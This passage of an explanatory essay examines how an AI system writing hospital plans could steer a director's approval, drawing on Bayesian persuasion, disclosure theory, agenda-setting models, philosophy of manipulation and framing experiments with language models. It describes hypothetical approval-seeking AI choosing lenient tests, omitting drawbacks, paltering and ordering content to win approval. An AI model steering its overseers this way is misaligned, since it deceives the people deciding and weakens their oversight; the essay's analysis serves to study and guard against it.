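All these designs assume that a forecast influences people through its content. Naito and Shirado (2026) found in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* that people can change their choices merely because they think an AI has predicted what they will choose, even if they never see the prediction. Their four preregistered online studies involved 1,305 people and used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory.

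Each participant saw two boxes. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. No AI made any predictions, but the researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. Their choice could not change what was in Box B, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

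In a study of 200 people, 41% gave up a certain dollar and took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study of 601 people, the figures were 45% and 15%. Chatting with an AI system beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, belief in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

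Predictions by human experts have this effect too. Another 303 people read short scenarios about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. They made the equivalent choice 11% of the time with no prediction, 27% with an AI prediction and 37% with a prediction by a human expert.

Naito and Shirado suggest that participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Someone who reasons this way expects to find $3 after taking only Box B. But this explanation fits poorly with what participants believed about the AI. On average, those in the larger study thought its predictions were about 62% accurate. At that accuracy, the same reasoning gives an expected payoff of about $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both boxes. Box B alone has the higher expected payoff only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Some participants may have thought it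 was, but those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates of its accuracy. Something else, perhaps a wish to act consistently with what they had expected to do, must account for much of the difference.

The stakes were small, and none of the participants was deciding whether to follow a plan. But a director reading a plan that includes a forecast of whether it will be accepted would be in a somewhat similar position. Leaving the forecast out of the text might not change that if the director knows that the system makes one.

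In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take both boxes. People in the second group increasingly took both boxes, but 31% still took only Box B in the final round. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed.

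## Steering a reader with true statements and a choice of options

Even if the hospital forbids false statements in its plans and someone checks every sentence, a system that scores its texts by their value if shown can still choose what to test, what to mention and which options to offer. Economists have worked out how far these choices can sway a reader who reasons without mistakes. Their models assume that the writer wants something other than what is best for the reader, usually approval of the plan regardless of its merits, so the results don't apply to a system with no stake in the reader's decision.

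### Choosing what to test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but must report the full result.

The same numbers apply to a director who reviews plans. The director and the system both know that 30% of plans are good. The director can't tell which ones, and approves a plan if it is at least 50% likely to be good. With no report, the director refuses every plan. If the system ran a perfect test and reported the results, the director would approve 30 plans in 100.

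The system can get more plans approved by using a worse test. Suppose it simulates each plan using only daytime arrivals. All 30 good plans pass, and so do the 30 out of 70 bad plans whose problems appear only at night. The system recommends the 60 plans that passed and describes the test accurately. Half of them are good, so the director approves all 60.

To see why the system stops at 30 bad plans, let r be the share of bad plans that it recommends. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recommended plan is good is

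P(good | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7r)

This is at least 0.5 only if r is 3/7 or less. At r = 3/7, the system recommends 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of plans. If it recommended any more bad ones, the director would stop approving recommended plans.

No other report could get more plans approved. A rational reader's belief that a plan is good must, on average across reports, equal the starting belief, here 30%. The director approves a plan only if that belief is at least 50%, so he or she can approve at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of plans. A director who required 75% would approve at most 0.3 / 0.75 = 40%, of which a quarter would be bad.

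The director knows how and why the system chose its test. Approving a recommended plan is still reasonable, because it has an even chance of being good. The system gains approvals from the test and loses none, because the director would have refused the failing plans anyway. If 60% of plans were good, the director would approve every plan by default, and the system would do best to report nothing.

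The report doesn't improve the director's decisions on average. Without it, the director refuses all 100 plans and is right about 70 of them. With it, the director approves 30 good plans and refuses 40 bad ones, so is still right about 70.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a larger version of this problem. An AI system has access to a string of facts, each 0 or 1, and its goal is to get the user to guess 1 as often as possible, while the user wants to guess correctly. Each fact could be whether a plan is good. If the facts are independent of each other, the system's best reporting rule leaves the user no better off than guessing without its help. If the facts are related, the user may gain, but by at most half the distance to a perfect score. For 100 plans of which 30% are good, the director could go from 70 correct decisions to at most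 85. Yachbes and Tardos also prove that the user's score rises by at most a factor of 3/2, and construct a case where it rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26.

### Whether the reader knows the rule

The 60% limit depends on several assumptions. The director and the system start with the same beliefs, the director reasons correctly, the system can't change or hide a result after running the test, and the director has no other source of information. A recommended plan only just reaches the threshold, so even slightly bad news from a nurse who has read the plan would lead the director to refuse it.

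Above all, the director has to know the reporting rule. If the director wrongly believes that only good plans pass the test, the system could choose a test that every plan passes, truthfully report 100 passes and win 100 approvals. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can't commit to a reporting rule in advance does no better than one who can, so 60% remains the limit when the reader understands the sender's strategy, but not when the reader is mistaken about it.

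Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that a deployed language model resembles a sender who has committed to a rule. The developer trains the model at great expense and then fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A user can learn something about the rule from the model's past responses. Collina and colleagues add that the comparison fits less well as AI systems begin to change over time and carry information between sessions.

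Fixed weights give a model a stable rule, but that doesn't mean anyone knows what the rule is. A programmer who accepts several plans a day will soon notice if half of them fail. A hospital reorganises its emergency department perhaps once in several years, so its director has almost no record to learn from. The assumption that readers know the rule therefore fits routine plans much better than rare, important ones.

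Researchers have started studying this kind of persuasion with language models. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) has one model act as sender and another as receiver, and searches for good strategies by changing their prompts. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuading model explains its own reporting rule during the conversation. This is closer to how people talk, but the explanation helps the reader only if it is true. To win approval, a model could describe a stricter rule than the one it follows. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, gained substantially more from persuasion. If that trend continues, knowing a model's reporting rule will matter more to readers as models improve.

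### Silence as bad news

A system may already know the facts and only have to decide which to pass on. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, shows that a sufficiently sceptical reader can learn all of them, and credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check each claim.

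Suppose a hospital plan adds 0, 10, 20 or 30 minutes to the wait at night, with equal probability. The system has the figure and can either state it or leave it out. Its goal is to make the director expect as short a wait as possible.

If the system never gave the figure, the director would assume the average, 15 minutes. A system with a figure of 0 or 10 would do better by stating it. Silence would then mean 20 or 30 minutes, an average of 25, so a system with a figure of 20 would state it too. Silence could then only mean 30, so the director learns the figure in every case, although no rule requires the system to give it.

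The same scepticism applies to vague statements. A director told that the wait will rise "by no more than 30 minutes" should assume 30, because a system with a lower figure would have given it. Milgrom proves that if both sides respond sensibly to each other, the salesman discloses everything relevant.

The proof requires that the buyer can detect when the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom points out that this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A director reading an AI's plan generally can't verify that.

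Suppose the system estimates the wait at night for only half of its plans, and the director can't tell which half. Silence might now be innocent. If a system with a figure of 20 or 30 says nothing, the average increase among plans that don't mention it is

(0.5 × 15 + 0.125 × 20 + 0.125 × 30) / 0.75 ≈ 18.3 minutes

A system with a figure of 0 or 10 minutes will still state it, but one with a figure of 20 or 30 does better by leaving it out. The director's guess of 18.3 minutes is correct on average, but the director will expect a plan that adds 30 minutes to add only about 18, and may approve it for that reason.

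This problem is much worse with real plans, because they have many possible side effects and the system may not know which ones matter to the reader. A director who assumed the worst about everything a plan didn't mention would have to refuse every plan.

People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Senders disclosed favourable information to receivers and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld. A hospital director seldom gets such feedback, because a longer wait at night may have many causes and perhaps nobody will connect it to what the plan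 left out.

A standard form for every plan makes some omissions easier to notice. If the form has a box for the wait at night, an empty box is easy to see. The empty box doesn't show whether the system has an estimate it left out, but the director can ask for one before approving the plan.

Even a reader who notices every gap may not have time to read everything. In another version of the model, Milgrom assumes that the buyer can absorb only a certain number of facts, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a plan has 40 predicted effects and the director has time for five, the system will report the best five. The director can infer that the other 35 are no better than the weakest of those five, but not whether they are slightly worse or disastrous. A short summary can therefore omit the most important effects without misleading anyone.

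### Choosing the options

A proposer can steer even a fully informed reader just by controlling which options are offered. Suppose the hospital has added no nurses to its afternoon shift, and its director would ideally add four. The director thinks each nurse above four is as bad as each nurse below it, so adding eight is as bad as adding none. The system gives most weight to waiting times, and the best plan by its criteria adds ten.

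If the system can make one proposal, which the director can only accept or refuse, the system will propose eight. The director has no reason to refuse, because eight is as far from four as zero is. Accepting it leaves the director no better off than before, although the system has hidden nothing and every statement in the plan is true. If the director might refuse in a tie, the system can propose seven instead.

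The general formula for the largest acceptable proposal is

largest acceptable proposal = 2 × reader's ideal − status quo

If the hospital had already added two nurses, the director would accept up to six. If it had already added four, the system couldn't persuade the director to add any more.

This is a simple case of a model from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), in which officials want the largest possible budget and voters must either approve the officials' proposal or accept a fallback set by law. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget officials can get. In Oregon, a local school district's fallback was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts.

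Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if officials can impose some taxes without asking them, though they admit this seems perverse. That power improves the fallback, so the officials have less to threaten voters with. Likewise, if the hospital's managers could add two afternoon nurses on their own authority, the most the system could get from the director would fall from eight to six.

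A system can offer several options and still steer the reader's choice. If it lists only eight, nine and ten nurses, the director will choose eight. Drexler's rule for making such lists would keep the option of four nurses, because it costs less than eight and so isn't worse on every count. But the director can't tell from the list whether the system followed the rule.

In the simple model, the director can't make a counterproposal. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process." Current software is often less restrictive. A programmer who uses Claude Code can edit a plan before approving it, and a director who can cross out eight and write four doesn't have to accept the system's number. A plan with 20 connected steps is harder to correct, because changing one may spoil the others. The model therefore fits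 best when the reader depends on the system to find any workable option.

Asking for another proposal may not protect a committee. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals to a legislature, adapting each one to earlier votes. When the policy options are varied enough, the agenda setter always gets their favourite outcome, whatever policy was in place at the start. This holds even though the voters look ahead and the agenda setter can't commit to later proposals. The result depends on disagreement among voters, since different majorities can approve different steps. A single director with settled preferences could refuse any step that led to a worse outcome.

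### Adding a second proposer

Suppose the director also asks a second system, which gives most weight to costs and rates adding one nurse as best. If the first system proposes eight, the second can win by proposing one, which is closer to the director's ideal of four. The first can then win with six, and the second with three. Each can keep winning by moving closer to four, until both propose it. Romer and Rosenthal describe the usual justification for this result in politics, where two candidates compete for office by offering what the median voter wants.

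Competition works in this case because the director's ideal lies between those of the two systems. If both systems had an ideal of ten nurses and gained only from the outcome, both could propose eight. Neither would gain by proposing seven, because the director would choose it and the result would be further from ten. If each also gained from having its own plan chosen, they would undercut each other until both proposed four. A reward for winning approval can therefore help the reader when systems compete, although it also gives each system a reason to leave out its plan's drawbacks.

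Collina and colleagues prove a more general result for AI systems that give advice. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to the user's aim. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which aims for good treatment but also favours a different company's drugs. Each sale one company gains is lost by another, so the biases cancel out in the average.

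With two models, let u be the value to the doctor and b the advantage to the first company over the second:

first model's aim = u + b

second model's aim = u − b

Suppose fully helpful advice would raise u by 10 and change b by some amount x. The first model would gain 10 + x by switching to such advice, and the second would gain 10 − x. These gains add up to 20, so at least one must be positive. If both models give bad advice, then at least one would do better by being helpful, so the arrangement isn't stable. This assumes that helpful advice has the same effect whichever model gives it.

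If the weighted average matches the doctor's aim only to within an error ε (epsilon), the doctor ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned model. Collina and colleagues also show that the guarantee holds if the doctor evaluates all the models and then consults only the best one. This version doesn't need the assumption about who gives the advice.

To see whether such averages exist, they had a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios using 100 variations of an original prompt. Its judgements with the original prompt stood in for the user's. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single variation. For films, where they used real people's average ratings, the error fell by more than 70%. A simple average did worse than the best single variation on films, so the weights matter. They also simulated up to six advisers competing for a user's choice,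 and in most cases adding a second adviser gave the user a significant gain.

Even if the available systems differ, they could all ignore the longer wait at night, and then no weighted average of their aims would include it. The theorem also assumes that users interpret the advice correctly and make the best use of it, and it covers only users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) examines when competition can also serve users who want different things.

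Competition among advisers can also bring out more facts. If two systems both tell the director everything, neither can keep the director ignorant by withholding a fact, because the other still discloses it. But two systems with the same interest might both withhold it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated, well-informed reader may not need competition, while competition generally isn't enough for a reader who is neither sophisticated nor well informed. Readers can manage with less knowledge and scepticism if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. For the hospital, a system that gains when the director refuses a bad plan would be more useful than another system that gains from approval, since it would have a reason to mention the night shift.

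## Manipulation and how it differs from persuasion

A system that offers a choice of only eight, nine or ten nurses can steer a director without making a false statement, and many people would call that manipulation. The word usually means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, and so do the regulators and companies that have tried to define it for AI.

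### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. One defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without noticing the message would be a clear case, though such adverts probably don't work well. Most everyday manipulation is less extreme, so a popular version of the account requires only that the influence be hidden. But people commonly count nagging as manipulation, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing.

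Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious of his wife. In Robert Noggle's version of this account, a manipulator can induce a false belief, induce an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or draw attention to something that matters little to the choice. Emotional blackmail is a counterexample, because a man who truthfully warns a friend that he will end the friendship unless she does as he asks hasn't tricked her.

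Pressure accounts explain the blackmailer case better. They treat manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor will plainly be upset otherwise. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

A definition could count both trickery and pressure as manipulation, but it wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle has since proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible, and that cases only resemble the clear examples to varying degrees. Writers also disagree about which account is the leading one. *Interpersonal Manipulation* names trickery, then argues that the account fails, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) names hidden influence.

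Trickery is probably the most useful of these ideas for written plans. A manipulative plan may depend on the director's reasoning rather than bypass it. If the first page lists the promised 76 minutes but no drawbacks, a director who approves the plan is reasoning sensibly from what is on the page. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation in general works this way, by using people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly.

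### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons, with the goals in the open. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. They describe manipulation as bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason.

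Deception means deliberately creating a false belief, and it doesn't require a false statement. Paltering, for example, is misleading someone with true statements. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes.

Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. It relies on the person's reasoning, because they can see that giving in is sensible. Nudging changes how a choice is arranged, such as which food a cafeteria puts at eye level, without removing options or changing what they cost.

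| Influence | Example in the hospital plan |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | The plan gives the 76 minutes, the evidence for it and the longer wait at night. |
| Deception with a false statement | The plan states that the wait at night will stay the same. |
| Paltering | The plan states, truthfully, that no afternoon patient will wait longer, so that the director will think nobody will. |
| Coercion | The system will write no rota at all unless the director approves this one. |
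| Nudging | The approval form arrives with "yes" already ticked. |

A plan that omits the night shift is harder to classify. It is deceptive if the system leaves out the figure to make the director believe there is no such effect. But the director who knew that the system had simulated only daytime arrivals believed nothing false, so that report wasn't paltering, even though the system picked the test to win approvals. Carroll and colleagues would probably call it persuasion, because they use that word for influence that a person knows about and meaningfully assents to.

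Philosophers still disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Much of the debate is about the psychological mechanisms a nudge may use.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues wanted to describe manipulation by AI systems whose designers never intended it. They characterise manipulation by four features, and a system that only outputs plans can have most of them without having any intentions.

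A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, whether or not it has a mind. Training on readers' approval creates such an incentive. How a system is scored doesn't by itself determine whether it will manipulate people, because a language model that only learns to imitate human writing can pick up manipulative habits from the novels and websites in its training data.

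Carroll and colleagues define intent by function, so the term can apply to a program. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more exact test. An AI system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

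A system that ranks texts by their value if shown meets most of these conditions for the director's approval. It had other texts to choose from, it predicted that this one would win approval, and approval raises its score. But it may have shut down long before the director reads the plan, in which case it can't observe the result. That seems a poor reason to say it lacks intent, since the prediction alone was enough to shape the text. A system that ranks plans by their value if followed fails Ashton's test for a better reason: approval doesn't raise its score.

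Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their beliefs or behaviour. A director may know that an AI wrote the plan but not how it was trained or how it ranks texts, and Carroll and colleagues leave open how much ignorance is enough to make the influence covert. Asking the director doesn't settle how much they know, because people can be wrong about how a system works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) includes a hidden objective in its definition of manipulation. A system that seeks approval would meet that condition if the director thought it was ranking plans by minutes saved.

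A system can cause harm without any intention to, as a faulty thermometer can. It is hard to decide which influences are harmful. Not all of them are, since a program that picks maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. One approach compares people with how they would have been without the system, but choosing that comparison involves value judgements.

A network trained on approvals may fall between having intent and lacking it, because it could repeat wording that used to win approval without predicting anything about the present reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to treat such systems, including calling their influence merely "manipulation-like" or blaming designers who took too little care. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account seems to fit best. It holds that a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence shows the target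 real reasons. A network that writes whatever has won approval, whether or not the plan is good, fits that description fairly well.

### Legal and company definitions in 2026

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes part of the wording. The article covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

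The word "purposefully" in the ban suggests that intent matters, but the word "effect" suggests that it may not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discusses a draft of the law, proposes a functional reading of intent, under which a systematic pattern of manipulation would count as intentional but a chance event would not. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban's goal as protecting people's ability to make their own decisions. But because the ban requires significant harm, a plan that misled the director but turned out well would probably be legal.

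The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside others such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The means can be deception, personalised targeting or persuasion, so whether persuasion counts as manipulation depends largely on what "distortion" means. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that companies that signed the code have met to discuss how to identify harmful manipulation.

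Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability threshold for manipulation. A model crosses it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and classes the risk as misuse, meaning that people might use the model to manipulate others. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still assesses harmful manipulation as a separate risk.

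Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use a definition that applies more easily to a single text. They separate the harm of interfering with someone's reasoning, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from the harm of a bad outcome. If a plan hid the night shift from a director, but the director rejected the plan anyway, it would do only the first kind of harm. They note that the EU's definitions rest mainly on outcomes. Before release, a developer can reliably observe only how a model behaves, so a definition based on the process is more practical at that stage.

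### Four ways to present a plan

Suppose 60,000 patients a year come to the emergency department, six of them die while waiting, and the plan would reduce that to three. The system could write that the plan halves deaths in the waiting room, or that it saves one patient in 20,000. Both are true, but the first makes refusing the plan much more frightening. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts health advice that gives facts with advice that uses fear to push people into a harmful decision. The claim that the plan halves deaths has something in common with both kinds of advice, because it is true and it frightens the reader.

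On the trickery account, whether frightening the director is manipulative depends on whether the fear suits the danger. Graphic smoking warnings are also frightening, but they aren't obviously manipulative. Three avoidable deaths a year are a good reason for concern. But if the system leaves out the total so that the director will think such deaths are common, it is paltering. Giving both figures would remove most of the problem.

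A form with "yes" already ticked is a milder case. Carroll and colleagues note that making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. The ticked box may affect the director in a similar way, although the director can easily see it and undo it with one click. The tick gives no reason to approve the plan, so it is manipulative if all non-rational influence counts as manipulation. But it applies little pressure, and it tricks the director only if it looks like someone's considered advice. The hospital can avoid the question by leaving both boxes empty.

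Next, suppose the system keeps the plan to two pages by leaving out the option of paying a nearby clinic to stay open until midnight. That option saves the least time, so cutting it is a reasonable way to be brief. But if the system cut it because the director would have preferred it, the same plan would be manipulative on most accounts. The director can't tell from reading the plan why the option was left out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could even exert coercive power over users who depend on it by hiding some of their options.

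Suppose an AI system condenses a 200-page plan for every emergency department in the country into one page for a busy minister. This summary omits far more, but the minister asked for it and knows that it leaves out nearly everything, so the omissions themselves aren't covert. However, the minister probably doesn't know how the system decided what to keep. Noggle's point about attention applies here. A page that devotes four paragraphs to new software and half a sentence to closing rural departments would mislead the minister even if every word were accurate. The minister is also the kind of high-stakes decision-maker that the EU's code refers to.

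### Whether any presentation is neutral

Some defenders of nudging argue that no presentation is neutral. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who gives both has to put one first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival rate. These defenders conclude that if the surgeon can't avoid influencing the patient, it isn't manipulative to choose the influence deliberately.

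The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a system that can't avoid influencing the director still isn't entitled to pick the wording most likely to win approval.

No summary is neutral in its effects, because something has to come first and most of the material has to be left out. But the method for choosing a presentation can be neutral between accepting and refusing. The hospital could list options in order of cost or at random, and neither rule would depend on what the director is likely to do. Such a rule can still favour some plans. For example, a standard form with no box for staff workload will make plans that exhaust the nurses look better than they are.

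The lack of a neutral presentation also complicates research. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who discussed a topic with an AI model to people who read information cards, which also favoured one side. The comparison shows how much more the conversations changed people's minds than the cards did, but not how either compares with a balanced account.

### Three tests for a presentation

The hospital could reword a plan and see whether the decision changes. Half of a committee would read a version that opens with the 76 minutes, and the other half a version that opens with the night shift. This test requires no access to the system, but it detects sensitivity to wording whatever the cause, and a reader who is almost undecided might be swayed by the difference between two honest versions. It also can't detect omissions that both versions share. If both leave out the clinic, the decision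 could stay the same however the plan is reworded and still depend on the director not knowing about the clinic.

Showing the reader everything afterwards and asking whether they endorse the presentation would catch that omission. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar idea for systems that recommend posts or videos, which is to ask users after they have changed whether they approve of the change. They warn that a platform's interests may conflict with what its users want. With plans, there may be too much for anyone to read it all, but the director could spend a day reading the full forecasts and discarded options for one plan in 20.

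But people sometimes endorse manipulation. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man manipulates a friend to keep her from going back to an abusive partner. She might well be grateful, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better. A director whose waiting times have fallen may be just as forgiving about the night shift, so the hospital should ask before the results are in.

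The most direct test is whether a person or process chose the presentation for its effect on acceptance. This distinguishes the two pages shortened for brevity from the identical two pages shortened to hide an option. But the test is too strict on its own. A doctor may choose the clearest explanation of a treatment because patients who understand it are more likely to agree, and that explanation still informs them. It helps to ask whether the same method would also win approval for a bad plan. A clear explanation makes a bad plan easier to refuse, whereas putting the night shift on page nine helps a plan win approval whether it is good or bad.

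Applying this test requires knowing how the system produces its text. If a separate program ranks the drafts, an auditor can read its scoring rule. If the system is a single network, an experiment may help. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. The hospital could therefore request the same plan twice, telling the system once that the director is undecided and once that the board has already adopted the plan. If the passage on the night shift moves from page nine to page one in the second version, the system probably arranged the first version to win approval. If the passage stays on page nine, the result is less informative, because a network that learned during training to put bad news late in a plan might do so for every reader.

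## Framing, order and omission in AI-written recommendations

Moving a mention of the night shift from page one of a plan to page nine matters only if the director would react differently. Experimenters can measure such reactions by keeping the advice the same and changing its wording, its order or what it leaves out. Most of these experiments have used shopping choices or invented emergencies instead of real plans.

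### Gain and loss wording

People tend to judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a starting point, and they take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that many people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble that might save everyone. Many choose the gamble if they read instead that 400 people will die under the certain option, although the outcome is the same.

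In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave 198 students four choices of this kind, without any AI advice. Before each choice, a student could open up to four cards with details such as cost, timing and side effects. When students opened at most one card, their choices in the gain scenarios differed from those in the loss scenarios by 19 percentage points. When they opened more, there was no clear difference.

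The design can't show whether reading the details protects a director from the influence of wording, because the students decided how much to read, and careful people may both read more and pay less attention to wording. The scenarios also differed in subject, with a disease outbreak and a reserve fund for gains and a storm and a wildfire for losses, and the gains always came first.

Chandramouli and Gernand put the same scenarios to six language models, this time with each topic in both wordings. Without cards, every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick). With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. These are older models, and they had to answer immediately. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models in which those that reason before answering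 were not sensitive to the wording.

The wording of a request for advice can affect the advice an AI gives. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure, and asked whether to go ahead. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and classed the answers as "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Switching between the two wordings changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but changed it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the scenario gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure.

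The framing changed the models' risk ratings about five times as much when an action had a 20% chance of success as when it had an 80% chance. A director who tells a system that a plan has an 80% chance of failing will therefore tend to get a more cautious answer than one who says it has a 20% chance of succeeding. In a smaller test on three models, Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities in a standard form, which reduced the share of cases with changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

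Three raters read 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced each answer. On a five-point scale, they rated the answers produced by the loss wording as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23). Their ratings of how certain the answers sounded did not differ significantly. The raters judged only the advice, so their scores don't show how many people would have acted on it.

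### Commands and descriptions

An AI system can tell a reader what to do or only describe the situation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the difference on 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about a man having a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

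One group decided alone. The others got advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers had trained the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came either as a command ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a notice that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

Without AI advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias. When the biased model gave commands, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Non-experts' odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high, respectively. When the same model gave flags instead, neither group showed a detectable difference.

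Adam and colleagues also measured how much the advice influenced people. A command from the biased model to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 2.82. If a clinician would otherwise call in 30% of cases, a command would raise that to about 55%. A flag multiplied the odds by 0.87, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. For non-experts, the figures were 3.82 for a command and 0.99 for a flag.

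The evidence that people follow commands more than flags is stronger than the evidence that flags remove the bias. The confidence intervals for following the advice don't overlap (1.81 to 4.40 for commands and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags). But the intervals for the effect of race on clinicians' decisions overlap a good deal (1.06 to 2.25 for commands and 0.76 to 1.65 for flags), so flags may have left some bias in place.

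Flags from the unbiased model influenced clinicians, with an odds ratio of 1.57, but had no detectable effect on non-experts. The biased model suggested the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found this unreasonable and started ignoring its flags. If so, the flags let clinicians use their own judgement, as a hospital would want its director to do.

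The two kinds of advice differed slightly in content as well as wording. On calls where the model didn't suggest calling the police, the command version recommended medical help, while the flag version showed nothing. But since the instructions tied calling the police to the risk of violence, a flag implied the same action as a command to call them.

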